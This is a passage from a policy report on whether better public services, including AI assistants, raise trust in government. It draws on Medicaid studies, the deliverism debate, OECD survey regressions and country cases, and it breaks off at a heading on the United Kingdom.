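Without the controls, the estimated 2014 rise in turnout is about 4 points and clearly above zero, so turnout may well have increased that year. The increase had disappeared by 2016, even though Donald Trump was campaigning to repeal the law that had given people their insurance.

Clinton and Sances tested whether chance could explain their results by picking 27 states at random, a thousand times, and treating them as the ones that had expanded Medicaid. Only 1.4% of these random sets showed a rise in registration as large as the real one in 2016, while 9.5% showed a rise in turnout as large as the real one in 2014.

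The rise in registration may have little to do with gratitude. A 1993 law requires public assistance agencies to offer voter registration, so some people probably registered because they were offered the chance when they applied for insurance. This would also explain why registration stayed up when turnout didn't. Clinton and Sances did not examine whether people knew that their insurance came from the Affordable Care Act.

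An experiment in Oregon also supports this. The state allocated a limited number of Medicaid places by lottery, so winners and losers differed only by chance. Baicker and Finkelstein (2019), in *The Impact of Medicaid Expansion on Voter Participation*, found that Medicaid raised turnout in the November 2008 presidential election by about 7%, which would be a rise from 50% to about 53.5%, for example. The increase was larger for men, at 18%. They found no sign of an effect on turnout in later elections up to November 2010.

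Losing Medicaid may also affect whether people vote. Tradeoffs (2023), a health policy news organisation, describes a study by Jake Haselswerdt and Jamila Michener that linked lower turnout to cuts affecting 170,000 people in Tennessee's programme.

Voting doesn't necessarily show trust, because people sometimes vote out of anger. Sances and Clinton came closer to measuring trust in *Policy Effects, Partisanship, and Elections* by looking at opinion. Using nearly 300,000 survey responses, they compared changes in states that expanded Medicaid with changes elsewhere. Expansion made people 1.5 percentage points more positive about the Affordable Care Act and 2.2 points less likely to support repealing it.

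That is a small change, but it is an average over everyone surveyed, including the great majority who gained nothing. In the border counties, expansion insured about 7 in every 100 working-age adults. If a similar share of respondents gained insurance, and only they changed their minds, then about one in five of them (1.5 ÷ 7) came to like the law. This is a rough calculation, since relatives and neighbours may have changed their minds too.

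The study measures opinion of the Affordable Care Act itself, which is the easiest thing for a newly insured person to credit. Trust in Congress or the federal government is less directly connected to their coverage. A quicker answer from a benefits office is also worth much less than health insurance, so an AI assistant should have an even smaller effect on trust in government. The one reason to expect a larger effect is that the Affordable Care Act was bitterly partisan from the start, while AI assistants in public services have not become a presidential campaign issue.

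### The dispute over deliverism

American Democrats have argued about a political version of the same question. The writer Matt Stoller coined the word "deliverism" and the journalist David Dayen developed it. In *Moving Past Neoliberalism Is a Policy Project*, published in Democracy, they argue that Democrats in government have to produce good economic results for voters as well as say popular things. They think Trump could defeat the establishments of both parties because neither had delivered those results for years. They blame policies on trade, deregulation and bank mergers for hollowing out the middle class, and think Democrats could recover by reversing those policies.

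Deliverism is mainly a theory about votes, but like the claim about AI, it assumes that people who get something good from the government will support it in return. Its advocates also hope that this will weaken authoritarian politicians. The English surgery closures are some evidence for the reverse effect, that people who lose a service withdraw their support, since support for the populist right rose where a surgery closed.

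According to The Bulwark's *Why ‘Deliverism’ Didn’t Deliver for the Democrats*, Biden's aides expected relief cheques to secure support early, and infrastructure and clean-energy spending to win back places where Democrats had been losing voters.

The best-known attack on the idea is *The Death of "Deliverism"* (June 2023), in which Bhargava, Shams and Hanbury call it "mostly wrong". Their main example is the temporary expansion of the child tax credit in 2021, which paid parents monthly and, by their figures, cut child poverty by 46%. When it lapsed, there was almost no protest. While the payments were arriving, the share of Black voters who said their lives had improved under Biden fell, though Black families had gained especially from the policy. By early 2023, 62% of Americans thought Biden had achieved little or nothing. Bhargava and colleagues also point out that more than 60% of Florida's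 voters backed a $15 minimum wage in 2020, while a majority voted for Trump.

When the money arrived, Bhargava was teaching a class of mostly working-class adults, and he asked who had received it. More than half raised their hands. He asked which of them were happy about it, and no hands went up. One student asked, "What's the catch?" The students expected the government to take the money back later, with penalties.

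A single class proves little, but the story shows how low trust can keep people from giving credit in the first place. People who expect a trick may see a generous payment as part of it. Ministers expect good services to create trust, but some trust has to exist before a good service can add to it. The people whose trust most needs rebuilding would then be the hardest to win over this way.

The rest of the evidence in the article is weaker than it looks. National approval ratings and the answers of Black voters as a whole reflect everything that happened in those years, including a rapid rise in prices, so isolating the credit's effect would require a comparison with similar people who did not get the payments. The credit was also temporary, and parents had little time to start relying on it. Bhargava and colleagues list several ordinary reasons why a good policy might bring no political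 reward: people may not know about it or who was responsible, it may be too small, or the programme may be demeaning to use. They put more weight on a long rise in unhappiness, which they think the authoritarian right has exploited with stories about identity and enemies that economic policy doesn't address.

*Delivering the Common Goods*, part of the same exchange in *Democracy*, agrees with Stoller and Dayen that policy must deliver but argues that this is not sufficient, and that it matters who shapes a policy and wins it. In a rejoinder included in *Deliverism*, the journal's collection of the exchange, Bhargava, Shams and Hanbury ask what would be a fair test of the theory if spending trillions of dollars was not. They have a point, because if its defenders can always answer that the government did not deliver enough, no result could count against deliverism. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez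 wrote in the same journal in 2025 that policymakers should aim to build power among the people they help.

Later studies with comparison groups provide better evidence. The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Breaking Down or Charging Up* compares voters in counties that got new clean-energy factories under Biden with voters in similar counties that didn't. The factories brought no detectable gain for Kamala Harris in 2024. Residents saw benefits from the factories but did not reliably connect them with federal policy, which fits what Gazmararian and colleagues found.

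The political scientist Leah Stokes disputes the conventional account that the climate law spent billions and voters rejected the Democrats anyway. In an extract in Political Wire's *Bidenomics Was More Successful Than People Think* (2026), she calls it "at best incomplete and at worst simply wrong". Roosevelt Institute's *The Receipts* defends the clean-energy policies on their economic record, noting that 74% of the money invested in major projects under two of Biden's laws came with commitments on labour or community agreements. This defence argues that the policies worked but leaves open whether voters noticed.

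The Biden years are strong evidence against the simple form of deliverism, in which results bring political support by themselves. They are weaker evidence against a version in which people reward results they can trace to the government. The factories were a poor test of that version because the money passed through companies and took years to produce anything visible. The child tax credit was a better test because it went straight into parents' bank accounts. It seems to have won little political support, but nobody in this exchange compared recipients with similar parents who got nothing.

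### Whom people would thank for AI

None of these studies involved AI, so what follows is inference from them. A man who has begun to look after his disabled mother, for example, may not know that he can claim a benefit for it. He might ask the assistant in the government's app, or he might ask a commercial chatbot on his phone, which tells him about the benefit and drafts his claim.

| | Government app | Commercial chatbot |
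| --- | --- | --- |
| Who seems to have told him about the benefit | The government | The company |
| Who made the form easier | The government | The company |
| Who asks for documents and makes him wait | The government | The government |
| Who pays | The government | The government |

When someone learns about a benefit from a commercial chatbot, the company gets the credit for the pleasant parts, and the government is associated with the queue, the request for documents and possibly the refusal. The person might conclude that the benefit had always been available and the state never bothered to tell them. Their opinion of the department could even get worse, although they are better off and the rules haven't changed.

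The department might still get some credit when people claim through a chatbot. The money comes from the department, and the American figures suggest that people recognise a direct payment as government help more readily than a tax break. The chatbot may also bring in people who would otherwise never have claimed, and so would have had no dealings with the department to remember. If the state's only aim is for people to get what they are owed, claiming through the chatbot and claiming directly both serve it.

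Whether people get help from a government assistant or a commercial one matters a good deal for the claim that better services can rebuild trust in democratic institutions. Far more British adults use commercial AI tools than have tried GOV.UK Chat. When Amodei imagines AI that gets people everything the law entitles them to, he leaves open whose AI it would be. Anthropic's model already answers questions inside GOV.UK Chat, and the company also sells its own assistant to the public. People could therefore credit the state for help they get through GOV.UK Chat, but credit Anthropic when the same model helps them through the company's assistant.

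An invented example shows how much this could reduce the gain in trust. In the chain at the start of the report, users gave the agency credit for half of their satisfaction. Suppose instead that the share is 60% among people who use the government's assistant and 20% among people who use a commercial one, and that six in ten claimants use the commercial one. The average is then (0.4 × 60%) + (0.6 × 20%) = 36%. With every other step unchanged, the gain in trust in the national government after two years falls from 0.075 points to 0.054.

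Full automation could reduce it further. If software detects from official records that the man has become a carer and pays him without a claim, he gets the money without going through the company or the app. But he may never learn what happened, like the Medicaid members who thought they had no insurance. Scholars Strategy Network's *Harnessing Local Politics to Ensure Lasting Clean Energy Policies* concludes from the Biden laws that officials should plan how to communicate benefits rather than assume they are self-evident. For an automatic payment, this could simply be a message naming the department and the reason for the money.

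Ministers would be tempted to put their own names on improved services. A neutral brand such as GOV.UK would probably work better with people who dislike the government of the day, because they could credit the state without crediting the minister. It would also give less credit to the minister who has to fund the service.

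## From trust in an agency to trust in government and parliament

Suppose a claimant gets a quick, accurate decision and credits the benefits office. The next step in the chain is spillover, in which she also comes to think better of ministers and parliament.

Researchers can look for this spillover by checking whether trust in officials and trust in politicians rise and fall together over time. They can also check whether people who are happier with services are more likely to trust politicians.

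### Trust in officials rose while trust in politicians fell

A team of political scientists assembled the widest evidence on trends by pooling 3,377 surveys of 5.3 million respondents in 143 countries, conducted from 1958 to 2019. The surveys offered different numbers of answer options, so the team reduced every answer to trust or no trust. It then estimated how trust had changed since 1990 in 89 countries that were democracies for most of the period.

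| Institution | Type | Change in the share who trust it, 1990 to 2019 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| National parliament | Representative | −8.4 percentage points |
| National government | Representative | −7.3 |
| Civil service | Implementing | +5.2 |
| Police | Implementing | +12.5 |

The team got these figures by fitting a straight line through the answers. A method that doesn't assume a straight line gives an 18-point fall in trust in parliament, from 52.5% to 34.5%. Trust in the legal system stayed roughly flat. Trust in political parties fell according to the team's main method, but the other methods gave less clear results.

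These trends weaken the case for rebuilding trust in parliament through better services. Civil servants issue passports and assess benefit claims, and trust in the civil service was already rising while trust in parliament fell. Bad administration is therefore an unlikely reason for people's loss of faith in parliament. Better administration could still help, since a remedy doesn't have to reverse the original cause, but anyone who expects it to rebuild trust in parliament has to explain why 29 years of growing trust in administrators didn't.

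Trust in parliament might have fallen even further without the civil service's gain. If three tenths of that gain had carried over to parliament (a share invented for illustration), it would have added about 1.6 points, and without it trust in parliament would have fallen by 10 points instead of 8.4. The trends can't rule this out.

The team also examined whether trust in different institutions moved together within each country from year to year. Changes in trust in parliament, government and parties had correlations of at least 0.81 with one another. Their correlations with changes in trust in the civil service or legal system were between 0.38 and 0.67. With the police they were only 0.11 to 0.17, so changes in trust in the police share at most about 3% of their variation (0.17 squared) with changes in trust in any of the three political institutions.

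The moderate figure for the civil service is the hopeful one, since people's opinions of officials and politicians are linked. But opinions of politicians may be shaping opinions of officials. A cabinet scandal, for example, could lower trust in the clerks who work for the cabinet. According to the OECD, trust in the civil service usually rises and falls with trust in the national government but changes less. If service quality drove both, one would expect trust in the civil service to change more. The OECD also finds that the gap in trust in the civil service between people who voted for the governing parties and everyone else has widened, which suggests that politics increasingly affects opinions of officials.

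There are many exceptions to the average trends. Trust in parliament had no clear trend in most countries, fell in about 36 democracies and rose in only six: Denmark, Ecuador, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland. In most of the western countries where it fell, it dropped sharply around the 2008 financial crisis, which had nothing to do with public services. In Latin America, trust in parliament, the courts and the police moved more closely together, and in many countries it rose until the early 2010s and then fell. Spillover would produce this pattern, but so would a crisis that discredited the whole state at once.

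The team interprets its results as a crisis of trust in elected representatives, not in the state as a whole. It worries that if people trust unelected institutions more and elected ones less, undemocratic leaders may find it easier to use the state in autocratic ways. If AI raised trust in officials but not in politicians, it would widen that gap.

### What goes with trust in each institution

Long-run averages can hide the effect of services on individuals' trust. Good service might make a person trust parliament more than they otherwise would, even as a recession lowers everyone's trust. The OECD's survey from late 2025 allows a more direct test, because the same people answered questions about services and about each institution.

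In the full report on that survey, the OECD (2026) estimated how trust relates to 27 perceptions of public bodies, from satisfaction with administrative services to the belief that the government bases its decisions on evidence. It compared people who trust an institution (a score of 6 or more) with people who don't, and left out everyone who answered 5. It then fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes:

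log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = b₁ × Satisfaction + b₂ × Evidence + … + background + country

Here p is the probability that a person trusts the institution. "Background" includes age, sex, education, money worries, trust in other people and support for the governing party. The OECD measured each perception in standard deviations from the average in the respondent's country.

The weights (b₁, b₂ and so on) are hard to interpret, so the OECD converted them into percentage points. A small rise in satisfaction changes a person's probability of trust, p, by b₁ × p × (1 − p) per unit, and the OECD averaged this across everyone. The value of p × (1 − p) is 0.25 for someone with a 50% chance of trusting the government and 0.09 for someone with a 10% chance, so the same small improvement raises the first person's probability nearly three times as much. This difference follows from the shape of the formula, which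 the OECD assumed. If that shape is right, better services do least to raise trust among the most distrustful people.

The table shows how many percentage points more likely people are to trust each institution when they score one standard deviation higher on a perception, with the model's other variables held constant.

| Perception | National government | National legislature | Local government | Civil service |
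| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfaction with administrative services | 1.9 | 2.1 | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| Government decisions rest on evidence | 6.0 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| The legislature balances different groups' needs | 1.5 | 4.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| People like me have a say in what government does | 3.1 | 3.4 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| I can voice my opinion on local matters | −1.9 | −0.1 | 5.6 | 0.7 |

Satisfaction with services has a stronger link to trust in the civil service than any other perception in the model. It ranks eighth out of 27 for trust in both the national government and the legislature. Chance alone doesn't explain the difference. The strength of the link is plausibly between 5.0 and 6.1 for the civil service and between 1.4 and 2.4 for the national government.

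The invented chain at the start of the report assumed that three tenths of the credit an agency earns reaches the national government. The regressions give a roughly comparable figure of about a third (1.9 ÷ 5.6). But the civil service is much broader than one agency, and a ratio of two associations doesn't measure how much credit passes from one institution to another.

Trust in each institution is most closely linked to how well people think it does its own job. People who think the legislature balances different groups' needs trust it more, and people who feel heard on local matters trust local government more. The OECD takes these links as a guide to what each institution should improve. On that reading, a government that wants people to trust parliament should work on how parliament represents them, because issuing passports faster would do less to build that trust.

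However, some of the pattern may come from the questions. Someone who trusts the government will tend to say that it uses good evidence, because both answers express approval of the same people. The 6.0-point figure for evidence therefore probably overstates how much trust a government would gain by using more of it. Satisfaction with passports and birth certificates overlaps less with trust in ministers, so this effect inflates its lower figure less.

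The OECD's *Views of government decision making on complex policy issues and trust* finds that trust in the national government and legislature is more strongly linked to confidence that the government balances the interests of today's and future generations fairly than to confidence that it will achieve other policy goals. Such confidence is also a judgement about politicians, so a similar caution applies.

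The OECD also ran the model for five candidate countries, including Brazil and Romania. In these countries, one standard deviation more satisfaction was associated with 2.7 points more trust in the national government, compared with 1.9 points among members. Services might matter more for trust where they are worse, but the candidates' figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 3.9, so the difference may be due to chance.

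### What changed trust between 2023 and 2025

These regressions compare people at one moment. To study change, the OECD used a decomposition, which splits the difference between two averages into a part associated with measured changes and a part that isn't. For example, suppose trust in a government rises by 5 points between two surveys, while the belief that it uses evidence rises by 0.3 standard deviations and satisfaction with services rises by 0.05.

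| Perception | Change, in standard deviations | Points of trust per standard deviation | Contribution to the rise | Share of the 5 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decisions rest on evidence | 0.3 | 6.0 | 1.8 | 36% |
| Satisfaction with services | 0.05 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 2% |

Other perceptions and people's backgrounds would account for some of the remaining 3.1 points, and the rest would stay unexplained.

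For each country where trust in the national government had changed by at least 4 points, the OECD estimated how much of that change was accounted for by changes in about 27 perceptions. The share was at least 40% in every country except Norway and Spain. Changes in how people saw decisions on complex issues, such as economic crises and long-term planning, accounted for far more than changes in how they saw everyday dealings with public offices.

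Views of everyday fairness, openness and integrity got worse in Portugal and the United Kingdom while trust in the government rose, and improved in Chile and the Slovak Republic while trust fell. These views do not include satisfaction with services, which the OECD classes as a matter of competence. Even so, the pattern gives little support to the idea that people base their opinion of the government on their dealings with its offices.

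The decomposition is weaker evidence about what AI could do. Satisfaction with services rose by only about two points between 2023 and 2025, too little to account for much of a change in trust, however strong its effect might be. The method shows that services did not cause the recent swings in trust, but it leaves open what a much larger improvement would do.

Causation may also run the other way. When a new government takes office, its voters may start to trust it and, for the same reason, to believe that it listens to experts. The decomposition would then attribute to the belief a rise in trust that the election produced. The OECD's model controls for whether people voted for the government, which removes part of this problem.

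### How much better services could add

The regressions also allow a rough estimate of how much better services could add to trust. The OECD reports that, among the 17 countries with figures for all three waves of the survey, the share of adults satisfied with administrative services rose from 64% in 2021 to 65% in 2023 and 67% in 2025. Applying the regression results to this rise requires converting it into standard deviations.

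If people's answers follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the share who are satisfied determines how far the average answer lies above the cut-off for being satisfied. The average is 0.36 standard deviations above the cut-off when 64% are satisfied and 0.44 when 67% are, so satisfaction rose by about 0.08 standard deviations. Multiplying this by 1.9 gives a predicted gain of 0.15 percentage points in trust in the national government over four years.

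A more ambitious target would be Luxembourg's 86% satisfaction, reported in Chronicle.lu's *OECD Survey Shows Strong Trust in Luxembourg Public Services* (2026). That is 1.08 standard deviations above the cut-off and 0.64 above the 2025 average.

| Rise in satisfaction | Standard deviations | National government | National legislature | Local government | Civil service |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
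| 64% to 67% | 0.08 | +0.15 points | +0.17 | +0.32 | +0.45 |
| 67% to 86% | 0.64 | +1.2 points | +1.3 | +2.6 | +3.6 |

The predictions in the second row are slightly high, because the 86% refers to people who had used a service, while the 67% covers all adults. If the starting point is instead the 68% of recent users across the OECD who are satisfied, the prediction for the civil service falls to 3.4 points and that for the national government stays at about 1.2.

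Even if every country ran its services as well as Luxembourg, trust in national governments would rise only from 40% to about 41%. Trust in the civil service would rise three times as much, widening the gap between the two by 2.4 points and continuing the trend that worried the political scientists who pooled the surveys.

The gain in the headline share, which ministers quote, may be even smaller. That share counts everyone, including people who answer 5, whom the main model leaves out. When the OECD counted them as not trusting the government, the link with satisfaction fell from 1.9 points to 1.2. The rise to Luxembourg's level would then add about 0.8 points to the headline share.

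By the same calculation, raising trust in the national government by 5 points through satisfaction alone would take a rise in satisfaction of about 2.6 standard deviations, and 99.9% of people would have to be satisfied. The model is least reliable for changes that large, but the result suggests how weakly satisfaction affects trust. If ten more people in every hundred were satisfied with services, trust in the national government would rise by about 0.6 points. Ten more believing that the government uses good evidence would raise trust by about 1.5 points, if that link were causal.

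Trust has changed by far more than the predicted gains from better services. Across 18 countries, the share of people who trusted the national government fell from 43.2% in 2021 to 40.8% in 2023, then recovered to 42.7% by 2025, according to the OECD. The 2.4-point fall in two years was about sixteen times the gain that better services would have produced in four. The OECD also reports that trust in national legislatures went from 41% to 39% and then 40% in a group of 19 countries. Satisfaction rose steadily throughout. The groups of countries differ slightly because not every country asked every question in 2021, but the contrast between satisfaction and trust is too large for that to explain.

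This does not refute the prediction. With about 2,000 respondents in each of 18 countries, the margin of error for a change in the average is around 0.7 points either way, even if the samples were random, so a gain of 0.15 points would be too small to detect. The fall after 2021 may have had much to do with the end of a temporary rise in trust that the pandemic seems to have caused in many countries, and with the inflation that followed. Better services may have raised trust a little while these larger forces moved it down and up again.

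The OECD has become careful about linking public services to trust. *Serving Citizens 2026* (September 2026) says that administrative services "can affect" people's trust in public institutions, and it promises governments higher satisfaction if they make services simpler and more integrated. That promise is easier to defend than one of greater trust in politics.

### Why the estimate may be too high or too low

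The OECD warns that its results don't show that any of these perceptions causes trust, and that perceptions and trust probably influence each other. The 1.9 points could be an overestimate, because in any one-off survey people's general mood or existing trust can affect how they rate services.

The OECD's model does more than most to account for people's general mood. It compares people who are alike in how much they trust strangers, whom they voted for and what they think about 26 other aspects of government. A generally cheerful person would trust strangers more and rate government more highly, so these controls remove much of the effect of mood. They also greatly reduce the gaps between groups. People who support the governing party are 26 points more likely than others to trust the national government, but only about 10 points more likely once the model holds the other factors constant.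 That gap is still five times the difference associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in satisfaction with services.

Some of the bias probably remains. According to the OECD's *Socioeconomic conditions, political agency and trust* (2026), people who feel they have a say in government are much more likely to trust it. One survey question can't fully measure that feeling, and the unmeasured part may raise both satisfaction and trust.

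The controls that remove the effect of mood can also hide part of the effect of satisfaction on trust. A woman whose benefit claim goes well may be more satisfied, and may also come to believe that officials treat people fairly, look after her data and explain things clearly. If those beliefs raise her trust in the government, her good experience caused the increase. But the model holds the beliefs fixed, so its estimate of satisfaction's effect leaves out any effect that works through them.

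The OECD's figures allow a rough estimate of how much this could matter. The estimate assumes that satisfaction rises by 0.64 standard deviations, to Luxembourg's level, and that those three beliefs rise by half as much. The links below are the model's estimates, in percentage points of trust per standard deviation.

| Change | National government | Civil service |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfaction, up 0.64 | 0.64 × 1.9 = 1.2 | 0.64 × 5.6 = 3.6 |
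| Fair treatment of claims, up 0.32 | 0.32 × 1.0 = 0.3 | 0.32 × 2.4 = 0.8 |
| Legitimate use of personal data, up 0.32 | 0.32 × 1.45 = 0.5 | 0.32 × 3.1 = 1.0 |
| Information easy to find, up 0.32 | 0.0 | 0.32 × 2.1 = 0.7 |
| Total | 2.0 points | about 6 points |

The estimate for the national government rises from 1.2 points to 2.0, which is still small. The increase would be substantial only if good service also changed what people think of political decisions. If the belief that the government uses evidence also rose by 0.32 standard deviations, that would add another 1.9 points, for a total of nearly 4.

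The optimists' case therefore depends on whether a well-run passport office makes people think better of how the cabinet makes decisions. People could reasonably infer from good administration that competent people are in charge. But they could also think that civil servants are competent in spite of the politicians. Trust in officials has long been rising while trust in parliament has fallen, which suggests that many people do think this.

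Comparing users with non-users gives a larger figure. The OECD found that people who had used an administrative service in the past year were 3 percentage points more likely than others to trust the national government and 4 points more likely to trust the civil service. They were also more satisfied with services (68% against 61%) and more likely to expect fair treatment, clear information and officials who refuse bribes. Under the regression's weights, these differences in satisfaction and expectations together predict a trust gap of about half a point for the national government and about 2 points for the civil service.

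The model accounts for about half of the gap in trust in the civil service, but only about a sixth of the gap in trust in the government. Some of the unexplained gap may exist because people who deeply distrust the state avoid its offices. But the OECD points out that people often have no choice about using a service, and it cautiously concludes that contact itself makes some of them more trusting. If that is right, contact with the state can raise trust in a way that satisfaction questions don't measure.

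The OECD suggests that public employees act as "ambassadors" for public institutions, and that meeting them improves people's views of those institutions. If so, AI that gives caseworkers more time with each claimant, like the tools that take notes for probation officers, could improve those views. AI that replaces caseworkers may help less, because claimants would get faster answers but no longer meet a public employee.

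## What happened to trust in countries that digitised their services

Several governments have already moved most of their services online, so their records are another check on the claim that better services rebuild trust. The check is rough, because wars, price rises and elections also change trust in the same years. The OECD figures below are the share of respondents who answered 6 or more out of 10, first in 2023 and then in 2025.

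| Country | Services | National government | Parliament | Civil service |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Estonia | Over 80% of recent users satisfied | 38% → 37% | 27% → 31% | 49% → 47% |
| Denmark | Satisfaction rose steadily from 2021 to 2025 | 44% → 44% | 47% → 45% | 44% → 43% |
| Greece | Much faster processing, overall satisfaction flat | 32% → 24% | 32% → 25% | 31% → 24% |
| United Kingdom | Satisfaction with hospitals and schools well below 2020 | 29% → 33% | 24% → 30% | 45% → 39% |

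### Estonia

Estonia has digitised its public services further than almost any other country. Social Europe's *Estonia's Digital Frontier* (2025) reports that, according to the Estonian government, every state service was digital by December 2024, including divorce. In 2025 the country scored 0.83 on the OECD's Digital Government Index, against an average of 0.70.

In 2023, 83% of Estonians who had recently used an administrative service were satisfied with it, compared with 66% across the OECD, according to the country note in OECD (2024). Yet Estonians' trust in their government had fallen from 47% to 38% over the previous two years, while the average fall across the OECD was 2.4 points.

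In *Trust in the government*, a commentary for Estonia's public broadcaster, Mari-Liis Jakobson writes that about half of Estonians have generally trusted their government. Estonia built its digital state while trust was at that level, and trust then fell while the digital state was still working well. Polls by the Estonian Government Office show how quickly opinion can change.

| Poll | Trust the government | Trust parliament |
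| --- | --- | --- |
| June 2024 | 39% | 41% |
| September 2024 | 31% | 27% |
| September 2025 | 30% | 29% |
| March 2026 | 36% | 34% |

Trust in parliament fell by 14 points in one summer. The September poll had 1,258 respondents, so chance could explain only a few of those points, and a change in online services seems unlikely to explain the rest. In the same poll, 84% trusted the police, according to ERR News' *Survey*. Social Europe attributes the fall in trust to economic insecurity, tax reforms and inflation. Support for the two governing parties fell from 44.5% at the 2023 election to 13% by the autumn of 2025.

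Other events may also explain the partial recovery. In March 2026, 71% of Estonians worried about energy shortages and only 38% believed the state could feel secure, according to ERR News' *Sense of security among Estonia's residents falls to lowest level*. Trust in the president reached 76% that month, after he had argued publicly with the government for several months.

Individual ministers get little credit for the services. Daily Baltic's *Herem tops trust ratings among Estonia's ministers* (2026) reports a poll in which 15% of residents trusted Liisa-Ly Pakosta, the minister for justice and digital affairs. That was slightly below the cabinet average of 16%, although she is in charge of one of the world's best-liked digital states. The most trusted minister, at 40%, was Martin Herem, who had only just taken over defence when the poll began. The pollster thought his years as commander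 of the armed forces might explain his rating.

The OECD's country note suggests that Estonians find political influence and parliamentary oversight lacking, which online tax returns don't address. Only 17% thought the political system let people like them have a say in what the government does, compared with 30% across the OECD. Only 24% expected parliament to hold the government to account, compared with 38% across the OECD.

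Estonia's record is enough to reject the idea that good services produce trust in politicians by themselves. Trust might still be lower without them, so the neighbouring countries are the obvious comparison. In 2025, 37% of Estonians trusted their government, against 36% of Lithuanians and 27% of Latvians. For the civil service, the figures were 47%, 43% and 37%. Estonia's lead over Lithuania is larger for the civil service, as one would expect if services mattered most for trust in the institution that runs them. But the three countries differ in too many other ways for a four-point gap to mean much.

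Estonia has good digital services, but many Estonians still have little confidence in government use of AI. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports whether people expected government agencies using AI to achieve six things: better tailored services, lower costs, protection of personal data, human oversight, openness about how they use it, and fair treatment. Across the OECD, 35% expected none of the six. In Estonia, more than 40% had low confidence, which seems to mean that they also expected none of the six.

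Estonians' answers may reflect their distrust of politicians, or they may know more about what can go wrong with software. Low trust can't be the whole explanation, because more than 40% of people in Norway and Iceland also had low confidence, even though clear majorities there trust the government. A government can't assume that people who like its online services will also welcome its use of AI.

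### Denmark

Denmark is often cited alongside Estonia as a model of digital government, and as a country where people trust the state. It is at least as plausible that this trust made digital services possible as that the services created it. Since 2014 Denmark has required most residents to receive official letters digitally, and a government can impose such a rule more easily if people already believe it will look after their data.

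Denmark is one of the six democracies where trust in parliament rose between 1990 and 2019. That period began before the web and ended with nearly everyone online, so the dates don't show whether the rise in trust or the digitisation of services came first.

Danes' trust in particular institutions is a better clue. In 2025, 77% trusted the courts and 73% the police, far above the OECD averages of 54% and 63%. Trust in parliament was 45%, eight points above average, but trust in the civil service was 43%, three points below average. If digital services had built Danes' trust, the civil service, which runs many of them, would probably have gained the most. Its slightly below-average score suggests that Danes' confidence in the state comes from something else, such as law and politics.

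Recent changes in Denmark fit this pattern. The OECD reports that Danes' satisfaction with administrative services rose steadily from 2021 to 2025, but between 2023 and 2025 trust in the government didn't change, and trust in parliament and the civil service fell by one or two percentage points. Trust in Denmark may already be near the limit of what better services can achieve. If so, that limit is low, since 56% of Danes still don't rate their trust in the government at 6 or higher out of 10.

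### Greece

Greece comes closest to what ministers hope to achieve with AI, because it has made a slow administration much faster. The OECD credits investment in digital services with drastically cutting processing times, including for new pensions. The economy has also improved. Unemployment fell from 16% in 2020 to 8.5% in 2025, and the state ran a budget surplus in 2024 and 2025.

Between 2023 and 2025, however, trust fell by 8 points in the government, 7 in parliament, 7 in the civil service and 11 in local government. The OECD suggests that trust lags behind real improvements, especially after deep crises. Greece lost a quarter of its national income in the depression that began in 2009, and trust in the government fell from above 50% in 2004 to 7% in 2012. It has not returned to its pre-2008 average of 44%.

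A lag is a reasonable explanation for trust that stays flat while services improve, but a poor one for trust that falls by 8 points, because a delay in gains would not lower trust. Two events unrelated to how quickly the state processes pensions may help explain the fall. The 2023 survey took place a few months after an election, when trust may have been temporarily high because the government had just been re-elected. In early 2025, huge crowds protested over the state's handling of the Tempi rail disaster, which had killed 57 people two years before.

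Greece is also a weaker test than it looks, because users' ratings of services improved only slightly. Recent users' satisfaction with speed and with staff competence each rose by four points. Based on the associations the OECD found between parts of a service and overall satisfaction, those gains would add less than one point to overall satisfaction, which stayed at 50% to 51%. Meanwhile, the share who expected fair treatment of benefit applications fell from 39% to 36%, and the share who expected the state to use their data only for legitimate purposes fell from 45% to 39%, according to the Greek business news site ot.gr.

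Processing times in Greece improved greatly, but Greeks did not become more satisfied with the state, and some came to think it less fair. Because satisfaction never rose, we can't tell from the Greek case whether more satisfied people would have trusted the government more.

### The United States

The clearest gap between satisfaction and trust is in the United States. Federal services scored 70.4 out of 100 on the American Customer Satisfaction Index in fiscal year 2025, according to ACSI's *Press Release Federal Government Study 2025* (2025). It was the fourth rise in a row and the highest score in 19 years.

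The Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, asks Americans whether they trust the government in Washington to do what is right "just about always" or "most of the time". The share who did fell from 24% in April 2021 to 17% in September 2025 (Bell, 2025, *Public Trust in Government*). Customer satisfaction was last this high in about 2006, when roughly 30% of Americans trusted the government, about 13 points more than in September 2025.

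A second series shows a steeper fall. The Partnership for Public Service asked Americans the OECD's question and found that 27% trusted the federal government in spring 2026, down from 33% in 2025 and 40% in 2022. The Partnership's *How trust in the U.S. government compares with democracies* reports that the United States would now rank 31st of 39 countries, level with Latvia. Pew's question sets a higher standard for trust, so its levels are lower than the Partnership's.

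Party loyalty explains much of the movement.

| Trust the government in Washington | May 2024 (Biden) | September 2025 (Trump) | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Democrats and those leaning Democratic | 35% | 9% | −26 points |
| Republicans and those leaning Republican | 11% | 26% | +15 points |
| All adults | 22% | 17% | −5 points |

Democrats and Republicans use the same passport offices and file taxes with the same agency, but their trust in the federal government moved in opposite directions when the presidency changed hands. It fell more among Democrats than it rose among Republicans, so overall trust fell. Trust among independents hardly changed, from 19% in 2024 to 20% in 2025, according to Partnership for Public Service's *The State of Public Trust in Government 2025* (2025).

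These figures are hard to reconcile with the federal government's account. *What is the Trust in Major Government Service Providers dashboard?*, a page on its performance website, describes individual experiences with public services as "primary drivers of trust in government". The government requires its major service providers to ask users about trust straight after a transaction. That is a sensible way to measure trust in the provider, but it won't show what happens to trust in the federal government after the next election.

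The American record is weaker evidence against a small effect on trust. The latest rise in satisfaction was about 0.7 points on a 100-point scale, and political events could easily hide any effect of that rise or of the similar one in 2008.

### The United Kingdom

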